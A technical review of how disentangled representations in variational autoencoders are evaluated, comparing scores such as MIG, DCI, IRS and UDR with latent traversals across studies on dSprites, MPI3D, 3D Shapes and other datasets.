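Mutual information depends on which values occur together, not on their order. If the 32 horizontal positions are numbered from 0 to 31, a latent could take the values 0, 2, 4, ..., 30 as the circle crosses the left half of the image, then 31, 29, 27, ..., 1 as it crosses the right half. Each value would still correspond to exactly one position, so the latent would carry all 5 bits and the gap for horizontal position would be a perfect 1. In a traversal with small enough steps, the circle would jump between the two halves of the image.

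Noise in a real encoder would probably blur neighbouring values, and the latent would no longer show which half the circle is in. Losing that one bit of information would lower the gap to 0.8, or to 0.6 if another latent encodes the half. Even 0.6 is about twice the score of a perfect grid rotated by 20 degrees.

### Two limits of viewing

Despite these faults in MIG, Watters and colleagues cautioned against relying too heavily on traversals. One reason is that faint side effects are easy to miss. If a latent moves an object and also changes its brightness a little, viewers may notice only the movement. The layout of the figure can hide larger changes too. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), participants struggled with traversals of horizontal position in dSprites, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images.

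Their other reason is that a traversal shows the latent space around only one point, and comparing traversals from several points takes a lot of time. For example, if another latent records which half of the image the circle is in, raising the folded latent moves a circle in the left half to the right and a circle in the right half to the left. Either row alone looks like a clean latent for horizontal position, so the fold is visible only when the two are compared. Watters and colleagues therefore printed a second set of traversals, from a different starting point, for their own claims about chairs and 3D scenes.

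Larger image generators have the same problem. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) found that the directions that produce the main changes in an image from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, differ severely from one starting point to another. The paper also varied two directions at once, which gives a square of images instead of a row. With GANSpace, a method that uses the same directions at every starting point, the images were fairly stable along each row but deteriorated in the corners of the square, which can't be reached by varying one direction at a time from the starting point.

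### Coloured shapes, where score and traversals agreed

On a more complex dataset, the broadcast decoder did better than the deconvolutional one on both MIG and the traversals. Watters and colleagues coloured the dSprites shapes at random, which gives eight factors: two for position, three for colour, and size, shape and angle. They chose both decoders' settings to minimise the training loss, without regard to disentanglement. The average MIG was 0.147 with the broadcast decoder and 0.052 with the deconvolutional one.

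For the traversals, they used the run with the median MIG for each decoder, which avoids the bias of showing only the best run. They varied each latent from −2 to 2 and left out the two least informative of the ten. With the broadcast decoder, they could assign each of the eight factors to its own row, while the deconvolutional model's rows visibly mixed factors.

The agreement extends only to the ranking of the two models. A model with eight cleanly separated factors should have a MIG close to 1, and 0.147 is only slightly more than a model would get if it separated one factor perfectly and the other seven not at all. Some of the shortfall may come from periodic factors, such as hue and angle, which a single latent cannot follow without a break. Some may also come from mixing between factors that viewers did not notice, which is the first problem the paper warns about.

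MIG was also misleading when the researchers changed the depth of the broadcast decoder. As they went from two convolutional layers to five, the average MIG rose from 0.076 to 0.173, while the number of latents in use fell from 8.3 to 5.7. Traversals showed that the deeper models were dropping factors, usually colour first and then angle. The average can rise even though a dropped factor has a gap of zero. In models with such low scores, many of the gaps must already be close to zero, so losing one of those factors barely lowers the average, and a small improvement in the others can outweigh it.

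The deconvolutional decoder behaved similarly. With three fully connected layers instead of one, its MIG rose from 0.052 to 0.144, almost level with the broadcast decoder's 0.147. But it used only 5.2 latents on average, compared with the broadcast decoder's 7.2, and its reconstructions were worse. Judged by MIG alone, the two decoders would have seemed about equally good.

### Should axis alignment count?

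Whether a near-zero MIG for a rotated grid is an error depends on how disentanglement is defined. Chen and colleagues designed MIG partly to penalise rotation and regarded unaligned latents as a sign of entanglement. Researchers still pursue axis alignment. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), for example, describes disentanglement as the search for the axes on which the true factors lie.

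Watters and colleagues disagreed. They wanted the model to separate groups of factors, such as position and colour, but did not mind how the axes were oriented within each group. They therefore accepted a rotation that mixes horizontal and vertical position, but not one that mixes position with colour. They also noted that the right axes are often unclear even for the true factors. Colour, for instance, can be described by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness, and MIG changes with the choice.

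A formal definition from the same laboratory, in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), supports them. It starts from transformations of the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into subspaces that each respond to only one group of transformations. A subspace may have several dimensions and any suitable set of axes, and the definition explicitly allows any rotation of the two axes for position.

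Some factors cannot be split into separate axes. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the turns in reverse order, so under this definition all rotations in three dimensions belong to a single subspace. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for such cases that finds the separate subspaces around each data point, even where no single set of aligned axes would work for the whole dataset.

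Carbonneau and colleagues go further than Watters and colleagues. They argue that if a perfectly disentangled representation is rotated about any axis, the factors remain independent but existing scores fall. They think a score should tolerate this and assess the representation from the right "point-of-view". Even a rotation that mixes position with colour would then not lower the score.

MIG and DCI disentanglement cannot distinguish an acceptable rotation from a harmful one, because they treat all pairs of factors alike. If a model with five factors is perfect except for a 45-degree rotation of two latents, its MIG is 0.6, because two of the five gaps are zero. Its DCI disentanglement is about 0.83, because each rotated latent scores 0.57. Both scores are the same whether the rotation mixes the two positions or mixes horizontal position with hue. A traversal does distinguish these cases,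 because the object moves diagonally in the first and changes colour as it moves in the second.

The case for alignment is strongest when a person or a program has to use the latents one at a time. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) says that alignment helps people interpret a representation, but that a decoder can read any rotation equally well. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, compared aligned and rotated latents in simulated environments. Their example is a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one latent mixes the positions of the two objects, a controller that changes only this latent also moves the knife. In their experiments, undoing such a rotation improved image editing, control, prediction and monitoring by modules that used only a few latents. It did not change predictions made from all the latents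 together, because a rotation loses no information.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether the axes of language models have any meaning. They matched each coordinate in one model to the most similar coordinate in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, so they are not arbitrary. They are not ideal either, because the best possible rotation did better still.

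### Rotating the axes before viewing

If a rotation is harmless, a researcher could undo it before making the traversals. Hristov suggested that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, might be all that is needed. He did not demonstrate this, because he used the known positions to find the sides of his rotated square. A square of evenly spread points has the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the sides from the diagonals. The problem extends beyond squares, because the VAE's penalty pushes the latents towards a standard normal distribution, which is unchanged by rotation.

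Zheng and colleagues confirmed this limit for normally distributed latents. Three classical methods, PCA, Varimax and FastICA, left the latents nearly as mixed as before. Their own method, DSReg, chooses the rotation that gives the fewest connections between the latents and the parts of the observation they affect. It works only if different factors affect different sets of observed values. The horizontal and vertical positions of a single circle affect the same pixels, so DSReg would presumably not find the axes here either, at least from the raw images.

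PCA can help when labels are available. In *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) start from the same kind of batches as the FactorVAE metric, with one factor fixed, but use PCA to find the direction with the least variance instead of picking a single latent. For a rotated grid with horizontal position fixed, this is the direction of horizontal position, along which the points do not vary. They repeat this for many batches, combine the results into one direction per factor, and compute MIG along these directions instead of the original latents.

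The largest change was for the AVAE, a variant that matches the overall distribution of the latents to the standard normal without adding noise to each code. Its average MIG on 3D Shapes rose from 0.08 to 0.67. Traversals along the new directions were consistent with the higher score. Each factor had its own row, and the only visible mixing was a slight change of object colour with shape. For β-TCVAE, the score rose only from 0.40 to 0.46, and the traversals still mixed object colour with size and wall colour with orientation. A smaller gain is expected for β-TCVAE because VAEs tend to align with the axes on their own, an effect that *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) examines.

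The new scores are not directly comparable with ordinary MIG, because the method uses the labels both to choose the directions and to score them. But they distinguish two causes of a low MIG. If the score rises sharply, as it did for the AVAE, the factors were mostly present along other directions, and a traversal of the original latents would have made the model look worse than it was.

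## Robot-arm images: six models ranked by scores and by eye

In *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019) computed five scores for six kinds of VAE trained on images of a robot arm, added up each model's scores, and also looked at the traversals. They found the traversals of the model with the lowest total promising, and concluded that all five scores were inadequate for evaluating disentanglement. Their numbers support a narrower conclusion, because most of the gap between the highest and lowest totals comes from one score.

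### Six models and one total

Abdi and colleagues wrote the study for a competition, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 : Disentanglement Challenge*, whose page lists 20,000 euros in prize money and five scores for each entry. The study used a version of MPI3D with simple computer-generated images. The six models were a β-VAE, a FactorVAE, a β-TCVAE, an InfoVAE (a variant designed to keep more information in the latents) and both forms of DIP-VAE. DIP-VAE-I penalises correlations between the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II between the noisy draws passed to the decoder.

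Each model had 20 latents and started from an autoencoder trained with the ordinary VAE objective, to prevent any of them from failing completely to reconstruct images. Training then held the KL divergence near a target that rose from 0 to 25, which gradually let the latents encode more detail.

The five scores were MIG, SAP, DCI disentanglement, the FactorVAE metric and the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS). Abdi and colleagues divided each score by the highest value among the six models and added the results, so a model that had the highest value on all five would total 5. β-TCVAE came first with 4.706, followed by FactorVAE (4.611), β-VAE (4.599), InfoVAE (4.591), DIP-VAE-I (4.351) and DIP-VAE-II (4.023).

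They then traversed the active latents of each model from one random image. In their view, none of the six was truly disentangled. But DIP-VAE-II had the fewest inactive latents, with twice as many active ones, and its traversals looked promising compared with those of models with higher total scores.

The verdict that no model was disentangled agrees with the scores. The rescaled scores only compare the models with one another, so a total of 4.706 out of 5 does not mean nearly perfect disentanglement. Before rescaling, β-TCVAE's five scores average 0.37, and its MIG is 0.20. Only the praise for DIP-VAE-II conflicts with the ranking.

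### One score accounts for most of the gap

β-TCVAE finished 0.68 ahead of DIP-VAE-II. The last column of the table shows how much each score contributes to that lead after rescaling.

| Score | β-TCVAE | DIP-VAE-II | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 0.646 | 0.340 | +0.47 |
| MIG | 0.203 | 0.163 | +0.19 |
| SAP | 0.132 | 0.111 | +0.15 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.392 | 0.359 | +0.08 |
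| FactorVAE metric | 0.458 | 0.584 | −0.21 |

IRS alone accounts for more than two thirds of the gap. On the FactorVAE metric, which checks whether fixing a factor also fixes one particular latent, DIP-VAE-II ranked second of the six models and β-TCVAE ranked fifth. The visual judgement therefore agreed with one score and conflicted with four.

IRS has so much influence because dividing each score by its highest value gives all the scores the same maximum but not the same spread. Across the six models, the rescaled IRS varies by 0.47 and DCI disentanglement by only 0.08, so IRS counts almost six times as much. Without IRS, DIP-VAE-I would rise from fifth place to first and β-TCVAE would drop to fifth, though the top five would be within 0.1 of each other. DIP-VAE-II would still be last, 0.21 behind β-TCVAE.

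Averaging ranks avoids unequal spread between the scores, and AIcrowd computed a mean rank for each entry. The six models have the same order by average rank as by total, from 2.7 for β-TCVAE to 5.2 for DIP-VAE-II. Without IRS, β-VAE would have the best average rank. First place therefore depends on whether IRS is included and how the scores are combined, but DIP-VAE-II is last either way.

### How IRS works

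*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) introduced IRS to measure how far a latent can move when the factor it encodes stays the same.

1. Pick a latent and a factor, say object size. Take all the images with one value of that factor and average the latent over them.
2. Let the other factors vary, and find the largest distance between the latent and that average.
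3. Do this for every value of the factor, and average the largest distances.
4. Divide by the latent's largest distance from its average over the whole dataset, and subtract the result from 1.

For each latent, only the result for its best-matching factor counts. The model's score is the average of these results, with more weight on latents that can move further.

For example, suppose that four independent factors are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that a latent equals horizontal position plus 0.3 times each of the other three. With position fixed, the other three can together shift the latent by up to 0.9. Its largest distance from the overall average is 1.9, so its IRS is 1 − 0.9/1.9, or 0.53. Position still explains 79 per cent of the latent's variation. IRS is low because it uses the worst case, in which the other three factors all shift the latent in the same direction. A traversal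 from one image is unlikely to show that case.

Suter and colleagues found a latent in a DIP-VAE that followed the object's size almost linearly. Among 50 latents from five models, it ranked in the top 18 per cent on a DCI-type score and the top third on a score based on mutual information, but in the bottom 4 per cent on IRS. Changing the object's position or orientation could shift the latent's value considerably.

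Their comparison of whole models resembles the later one on MPI3D. β-TCVAE had the highest IRS (0.72) and the lowest DCI-type score (0.16), partly because few of its latents were active. DIP-VAE had the highest DCI-type score (0.39) but an IRS of only 0.43. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found the same tendency in a far larger set of models, where DIP-VAE-I consistently had a lower IRS than the other methods but comparable scores on the other metrics. The low IRS of the DIP-VAEs in Abdi and colleagues' table is therefore unsurprising.

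Although the size latent shows that a low IRS can reveal a real fault, a high IRS is weak evidence of a good model. AIcrowd gave one competition entry an IRS of 0.62, which ranked 70th, although its MIG was 0.01 and its ranks on the other four scores were between 269th and 315th. Its FactorVAE metric was exactly zero, which is worse than guessing, so presumably none of its latents varied enough to count as active. Another entry had an IRS of 0.664, above β-TCVAE's 0.646, with a MIG of 0.013. The divisor in the fourth step may explain these high IRS values. If a latent is almost constant but takes extreme values for a few images, the divisor is large and the average in the third step is small, so the latent gets a high IRS without encoding anything useful.

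Carbonneau and colleagues found further problems with IRS. Even a perfect code scored below 1 when they grouped neighbouring factor values into bins, and the score also fell if the data contained unlabelled factors. Researchers still rely on IRS. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), for example, judges other scores partly by how well they correlate with it.

### Scores that measure different properties

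*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* cites the inconsistency that Abdi and colleagues reported as a reason for analysing the scores mathematically. It attributes such disagreements to the scores measuring different properties. MIG and SAP measure whether each factor is captured by a single latent, while DCI disentanglement and the two classifier-based metrics measure whether each latent captures a single factor, so a disagreement does not prove that any of the scores is wrong.

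With so many active latents, DIP-VAE-II may have stored some factors more than once, which could explain part of its result. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code with two copies of each angle. It scored 0 on MIG and SAP but 1.0 on the FactorVAE metric and DCI disentanglement. Traversals of such copies would also look clean. DIP-VAE-II has a similar pattern, with clear losses on MIG and SAP, a small loss on DCI disentanglement and a good result on the FactorVAE metric. Duplication does not explain its low IRS, because the code with duplicates scored 0.9 on IRS. Abdi and colleagues did not report which factors each latent encoded, so the explanation remains untested.

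*Sober Look* gives a clearer example of the same kind from 3D Shapes, comparing traversals of a FactorVAE with a MIG of 0.66 and a DIP-VAE-I with a MIG of 0.33. The two look about equally disentangled, and the DIP-VAE-I arguably looks better because one of the FactorVAE's latents also changes the shape slightly. The DIP-VAE-I also has the higher DCI disentanglement score, 0.94 compared with 0.77. The study notes that searching for models with conflicting scores finds similar examples for other metrics. These examples show that such conflicts can occur, but not how often.

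The mathematical analysis found that, of the five scores it examined, only MIG reliably measured even the property it was meant to capture. SAP, for instance, was 0.98 for a code in which two latents each held one factor but a third mixed the 25th powers of both. DCI disentanglement was only 0.6 for a code with 11 factors in which 80 per cent of each latent's importance was for one factor and 2 per cent for each of the others. Abdi and colleagues were therefore partly right about the scores, but these counterexamples are much stronger evidence than their traversals.

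The analysis also casts doubt on the total of MIG and the FactorVAE metric, because it combines two properties, and a model can gain on one while losing on the other. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend a separate score for each property. They also recommend separate scores for each factor, because an average doesn't show whether a model is mediocre on all factors or fails on only a few.

### What a thin display can hide

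Abdi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not searched enough settings for the six methods and that the competition's eight-hour limit on training was too short. They reported one value per method for each score, with no spread over repeated runs, so a small difference such as 0.392 versus 0.389 on DCI disentanglement may be due to chance.

The visual evidence is even weaker. The paper gives no rule for what counts as promising, and it doesn't mention any viewers who were independent of the authors or who did not know the scores. Researchers have since run controlled tests of how people read traversals.

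Using one starting image per model makes the comparison partly a matter of luck. Suppose a latent for object size also changes the colour, but only from 30 per cent of starting images. With one random image, there is a 70 per cent chance that the fault doesn't show. With ten, that chance falls to 3 per cent. If two equally good models share this fault and each gets one random image, there is a 42 per cent chance that the fault shows in only one figure, which would make the models look different.

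*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* has a more recent figure of this kind, with one row per latent for 3D Shapes. The paper describes one row as changing only the angle and another as mixing several properties. One example of mixing is enough to prove that a latent is entangled, but a clean row shows only that the latent changed a single property from that starting image.

Selecting which examples to show makes a figure more misleading, because the examples are no longer random. If one training run in ten produces clean traversals, there is an 88 per cent chance that the best of 20 runs will look clean. Choosing the best starting image has a similar effect. Leaving out inactive latents, as Abdi and colleagues did, is a milder form of selection, but it still affects the comparison. DIP-VAE-II's figure had more rows in which the image changed, which may be partly why it looked promising.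 Extra active latents can capture more factors, but they can also be duplicates or mixtures.

### Traversals that agreed with the scores

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, found that traversals on MPI3D and 3D Shapes agreed with the scores. They tested whether an encoder becomes disentangled just by learning several tasks at once. For each dataset they generated ten artificial tasks. In each task, a random neural network computed a number from the true factors, and the model had to predict that number from the image. They compared an encoder trained on all ten tasks with encoders trained on one task and with an untrained encoder. Since none of these had a decoder, they froze the encoders and trained a decoder for each.

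On MPI3D, the FactorVAE metric was 0.36 for the multi-task encoder and averaged 0.21 for the single-task encoders. On 3D Shapes, the values were 0.59 and 0.27. DCI disentanglement was also higher for the multi-task encoder, though only 0.10 on MPI3D and 0.15 on 3D Shapes. In the multi-task encoder's traversals, Maziarka and colleagues saw properties of the object change independently, though not completely. In the single-task traversals on 3D Shapes, the only change was in the wall's colour.

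This visual evidence was as limited as that of Abdi and colleagues, with one random image and one encoder of each kind. But the contrast between models was much larger, because one encoder had to retain information for ten tasks and another for only one. Abdi and colleagues compared six VAEs with similar scores.

The encoders differed in reconstruction error as well as disentanglement. On 3D Shapes, the error was 0.008 with the multi-task encoder and 0.082 with the single-task one, and on MPI3D it was 0.0009 and 0.0061. A decoder that cannot reconstruct an object cannot show one of its properties changing, so the multi-task traversals would have looked better even if both encoders had mixed the factors equally.

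Some scores also conflict with the visual ranking for the untrained encoder, whose traversals Maziarka and colleagues called the least informative. Its FactorVAE metric of zero fits that judgement, but on both datasets its DCI disentanglement was slightly higher than the single-task average, and its images could be reconstructed with less error. A regression model also predicted the true factors better from its latents than from those of the single-task encoders.

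## Comparing models trained from different random seeds

Researchers also use traversals to compare two models with each other instead of with a list of known factors. Typically the models share a dataset and training procedure and differ only in their random seed. If both have a latent that rotates the object, rotation is probably a real property of the data, but a latent that appears in only one model may be an accident of that training run.

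### Matching the rows of two models

A person can make the comparison in four steps.

1. Traverse every latent of both models from the same starting images and over the same range.
2. Set aside the flat rows and note what changes in each of the others.
3. Pair the rows that show the same change, whatever their places in the two figures.
4. List the rows that have no partner.

The order of the latents is arbitrary, since nothing in training ties horizontal position to the third latent rather than the eighth. The direction is also arbitrary, so as the latent increases, the object may move right in one model and left in another. Five active latents have 120 possible orders and 32 combinations of direction, which makes 3,840 codes that a reader should treat as the same.

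A model may also lack a factor. If one model has latents for position and size and the other has them only for position, the position rows match but the size row has no match. A row that mixes factors usually has no match either, because the other model is unlikely to contain the same mixture.

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) published comparisons of this kind for six types of VAE. They plotted all ten latents of each model in their original order and used the same colour for rows that seemed to have the same meaning. Some models had nearly the same set of rows, apart from order, direction and a few missing factors. In others, few rows had an obvious meaning, and matching rows were hard to find.

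Comparing traversals by eye is slow. Fifty random seeds make 1,225 pairs of models, and if each model has ten latents, each pair of models has 100 possible pairs of rows.

### Why a match is not guaranteed

Two models can reconstruct the data equally well but have no latents in common. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius give the example of a code for faces with one latent each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. A rotation turns the first latent into 0.75 times the head angle plus 0.25 times the skin brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length, and the other two into similar mixtures. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images.

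The KL penalty doesn't rule out the rotated code, because the standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the VAE's objective has the same value for every rotation if the encoder can rotate its noise along with its means. There are infinitely many rotations, so nothing in this objective makes two training runs arrive at the same latents. The rotated grids of the moving-circle models are an example with two latents.

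### Why VAEs often match anyway

In practice, a VAE's encoder draws the noise for each latent independently, so the noise can be stretched along a latent but not along a diagonal between two latents. Researchers adopted this restriction because it simplifies the calculations, but Rolínek and colleagues showed that it also pushes the decoder towards a particular set of axes.

They illustrate this with a decoder that has two latents and three outputs, which can stand for pixels. Raising the first latent by one unit changes the pixels by 4, −3 and 5, and raising the second changes them by 1, 1 and −1. If the noise has variance a in the first latent and b in the second, it adds an expected squared error of

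(4² + 3² + 5²) a + (1² + 1² + 1²) b = 50a + 3b.

Smaller variances reduce the error but increase the KL penalty. For active latents, fixing the penalty amounts to fixing the product of the two variances, a and b. If the product is 1, the error is lowest, at 24.5, when a = 0.24 and b = 4.1. The influential latent therefore gets little noise and the other gets a lot.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the error to 30.5a + 22.5b. Both latents now affect the pixels strongly, so noise in either one adds a lot of error, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. The reconstructions without noise are as good as before, but training adds noise, so it favours the unrotated code.

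The original axes are about 5 degrees from the best ones. Rotating them by that amount would lower the error to 23.2, the minimum for this decoder. The effects of the two latents would then be orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their changes at each pixel and adding the products gives zero. The main theorem extends this to nonlinear decoders, where it holds for small steps around each image. PCA chooses its axes in a similar way.

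Only the order and sign of the latents can still differ between seeds, and a person comparing traversals can allow for that. But rotations are ruled out only if the latents differ in how strongly they affect the image. Moving a circle sideways changes the image as much as moving it upwards, so every rotation of the two position axes gives the same training loss. That would explain why the moving-circle grids came out at an angle. The preferred axes also depend on pixels rather than meaning, so they may not be the ones a person would name.

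Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the restriction. They trained a β-VAE whose noise could stretch in any direction. On dSprites, it averaged 0.12 on an adapted version of MIG, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder with no noise. They also measured how far each decoder was from orthogonality, where 0 is perfect. The ordinary β-VAE scored 0.76, the unrestricted one 1.73 and a random decoder 1.86.

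Later theory supports them. Kumar and Poole, in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020), derived a general relation between the shape of the encoder's noise and the decoder's response to small changes, and independent noise again favours orthogonal effects. According to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), unrestricted noise allows infinitely many solutions, and the restriction leaves a finite number of them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) added such a preference to normalising flows, which are invertible models that lack one, and found that disentanglement improved.

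### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Duan and colleagues' Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) scores VAEs by how closely their latents agree across random seeds, which requires no labels. It mainly assumes that disentangled VAEs tend to learn the same latents, whereas each entangled VAE mixes the factors differently. If so, agreement between seeds could be a sign of disentanglement.

1. Train models with several settings, and with several random seeds for each setting.
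2. For each model, pick other models with the same settings and different random seeds.
3. Score the similarity of the model to each of them.
4. Take the median of these scores as the model's UDR.

The third step starts with a similarity matrix, which has one row for each latent of the first model and one column for each latent of the second. To fill it, Duan and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with both models and rescaled the latents. They then used lasso regression to predict each latent of one model from all the latents of the other. Each entry is the absolute value of a regression weight, so a reversed latent counts as much as one that runs in the same direction. Using rank correlations instead gave similar results.

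A good match has one large entry in each row and column, in any position. For each active latent, let r be the largest entry in its row or column and s the sum of all the entries there. If the two models have d₁ and d₂ active latents, their similarity is

1/(d₁ + d₂) × [Σ r²/s over the rows + Σ r²/s over the columns],

where both sums include only active latents. A latent counts as active if its KL divergence is above 0.01. Dividing by s lowers the score when a latent resembles several latents in the other model.

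Suppose each model has two active latents, and the matrix comparing them has entries of 0.9 for the matching pairs and 0.1 elsewhere. Every row and column then contributes 0.9²/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.81, so the score, which is the average of these contributions, is 0.81. If all four entries are 0.7, each row and column contributes 0.7²/1.4 = 0.35, and the score is 0.35. A rotation of 45 degrees between the two models would produce roughly this second matrix. If both models had the same rotation, the matrix would have ones for the matching pairs and zeros elsewhere, and the score would be 1.

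UDR compares a model's latents with those of another model, whereas MIG compares them with labelled factors. A model can therefore score well on UDR with any set of axes, provided the other models share them. Duan and colleagues regard this as an advantage over supervised scores, which depend on how the labels describe a property such as colour.

The score only partly allows for missing factors. If one model has perfect latents for the two positions and the other has those two plus one for size, four of the five terms are 1 and the size term is 0, so the score is 0.8. If both models lack the size latent, the score is 1.

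### Agreement across 5,400 models

Duan and colleagues computed UDR for 5,400 models, covering six types of VAE, six settings, 50 random seeds and three datasets. For the 3,600 models trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes, they could compare UDR with the β-VAE metric, the FactorVAE metric, MIG and DCI disentanglement, using scores from an earlier study.

The average rank correlation between UDR and the supervised scores was 0.54. It was 0.60 for a version of UDR that compares models across all settings, but this version was run on only a fifth of the models because it needs many more pairs. The supervised scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means that UDR and a supervised score rank two random models in the same order about 69 per cent of the time. Two supervised scores would do so about 74 per cent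 of the time.

These averages cover three of the six types of VAE, and the individual correlations vary widely. For β-TCVAE, the correlation between UDR and MIG was 0.40 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other. UDR was more consistent for comparing settings, where broadly the same ones looked promising under UDR and the supervised scores.

A few comparisons per model are enough for a rough ranking. In one test with β-VAEs on dSprites, UDR's correlation with the β-VAE metric was 0.51 when each model was compared with five others and 0.61 when it was compared with 45.

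### Where the traversals favoured UDR

When UDR and the supervised scores disagreed, Duan and colleagues looked at traversals. One figure shows the model with the highest UDR from each of four types of VAE. The β-TCVAE and the β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607). Duan and colleagues judged the β-VAE's traversals to be clearly more disentangled, in line with its higher UDR, and concluded that supervised scores can be too optimistic.

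The FactorVAE metric can give a high score to latents that mix factors, which could produce this result. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because Duan and colleagues counted a UDR above 0.4 as high when they sorted models into bands to test whether good models resemble each other. By that standard, the β-TCVAE with a UDR of 0.444 also belongs among the models with clear and similar latents.

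The worst disagreement was between UDR and DCI disentanglement, for β-VAEs trained on dSprites. Duan and colleagues picked six models from different parts of the scatter plot of the two scores. Three had a high UDR and a low DCI score, and their traversals looked disentangled. Two had a low UDR and a high DCI score, and one scored poorly on both. The traversals of these three models looked entangled. Duan and colleagues attributed the disagreement to DCI disentanglement.

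### Cars, faces and photographs without full labels

The 3D Cars dataset has labels for 199 car models and 24 viewing angles, but not for other factors, such as colour. Supervised scores are therefore a poor fit, and looking at traversals was the only check on UDR. Duan and colleagues showed traversals of a β-VAE with one of the best UDR scores from three starting images, and each latent had the same effect every time. The traversals of a low-scoring β-VAE were hard to interpret. But the main figure shows the low-scoring model from only one starting image, so readers can't check whether its latents were also consistent.

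They repeated the test with β-VAEs trained on photographs of celebrities and on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. For each dataset they picked three models at random with a UDR above 0.6 and three with a UDR below 0.3. The high-scoring models had latents that were easier to interpret and more similar from model to model, even on ImageNet, where the models reconstructed only the coarsest features of the photographs. A model can therefore have a high UDR while leaving out nearly all the detail in an image.

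### How independent was the visual check?

UDR uses only the encoders, while a traversal's images come from the decoder. The traversals could have disagreed with UDR, for example if two encoders responded to the same property but their decoders rendered it differently. Duan and colleagues also chose models at random within each band, so their comparison between models is better evidence than one based on a hand-picked pair.

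But they were judging their own method, and they don't mention any viewers who didn't know the scores. In the two cases of disagreement, they chose the models based on the models' scores.

A more basic problem is that viewers and UDR can overlook the same fault. Duan and colleagues greyed out the inactive latents in their figures on disagreement, and a viewer who judges whether the remaining rows are clean may not notice that a factor is missing. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) give an example of a model with a high UDR (0.899) but a low MIG (0.198) and DCI disentanglement (0.210). The model had separated only the factors that change the most pixels.

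A low MIG is expected when factors are missing. The low DCI score is more surprising, since DCI disentanglement in theory ignores missing factors. It is probably low because tree-based predictors usually rescale the importances to add up to 1 for each factor, even one they cannot predict. If a model separates two of five factors perfectly and chance splits the importance of the other three evenly between its two latents, DCI disentanglement is only 0.17. Some of the β-VAEs that Duan and colleagues defended against their DCI disentanglement scores may also have had clean rows and missing factors.

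Two further tests of UDR did not use visual judgements. The first compared it with fairness, meaning how little a classifier's predictions change when a sensitive factor changes. UDR had an average rank correlation of 0.8 with fairness, compared with 0.72 for the supervised scores in earlier work. The second test used COBRA, an agent that learns to group shapes by colour. Its speed of learning correlated at 0.56 with the UDR of the representation it used, and it needed about 66 per cent fewer steps to reach a 90 per cent success rate with the best representation by UDR than with the worst. The 30 representations came from three values of β, so some of the correlation may be due to β itself. Both tests support UDR as a guide to useful models, but neither shows that the visual judgements were right.

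### What UDR rewards and what it misses

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR does not penalise missing factors and that models with fewer factors often score higher. They prefer to report the number of active latents separately and let the user choose the best model for a given number.

The formula adds to this tendency. If two models each have two active latents and one code is an even mixture of the other, the score is 0.35. With four latents, an even mixture makes every entry 0.5, and the score is 0.5²/2, or about 0.13. Entangled models with few latents therefore have a higher baseline score, so a given score is weaker evidence of disentanglement with two latents than with four.

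Estermann and colleagues used UDR to guide training. They trained groups of five models with the same settings, kept the settings whose groups had the highest UDR, varied them and continued. The groups consistently learned the factors with the largest effect on the image and then stopped learning new ones. This fits the theory, since a PCA-like preference is strongest for such factors. Because the groups were consistent, Estermann and colleagues used the learned latents as labels. They then selected images in which those latents barely varied and trained again, so that the models had to find other factors. A final model trained on all the collected labels had higher MIG and DCI disentanglement than earlier unsupervised methods on dSprites and 3D Shapes.

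UDR also gives a good model a low score if most of the models it is compared with are bad. The score is a median, so at least half of the comparisons have to show a close match. If 20 of 50 random seeds lead to the same perfect code and the other 30 to different entangled ones, each perfect model matches only 19 of the other 49. Duan and colleagues call this a herd effect and recommend comparing models across all settings when the aim is to pick a single model. The wider comparison helps only if other settings produce good models more often.

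The opposite error would occur if a training recipe led every random seed to the same mixture of factors. UDR would then be high, although each traversal would show the mixture. The explanation by Rolínek and colleagues makes this unlikely for factors with different effects on the image, but they tested it only on the ordinary VAE and the β-VAE. Duan and colleagues found that all the other types of model except DIP-VAE-I also switch off some of their latents, which the explanation assumes. For a new type of model, they advise testing UDR first on datasets with known factors, and looking at traversals of models with high and low scores.

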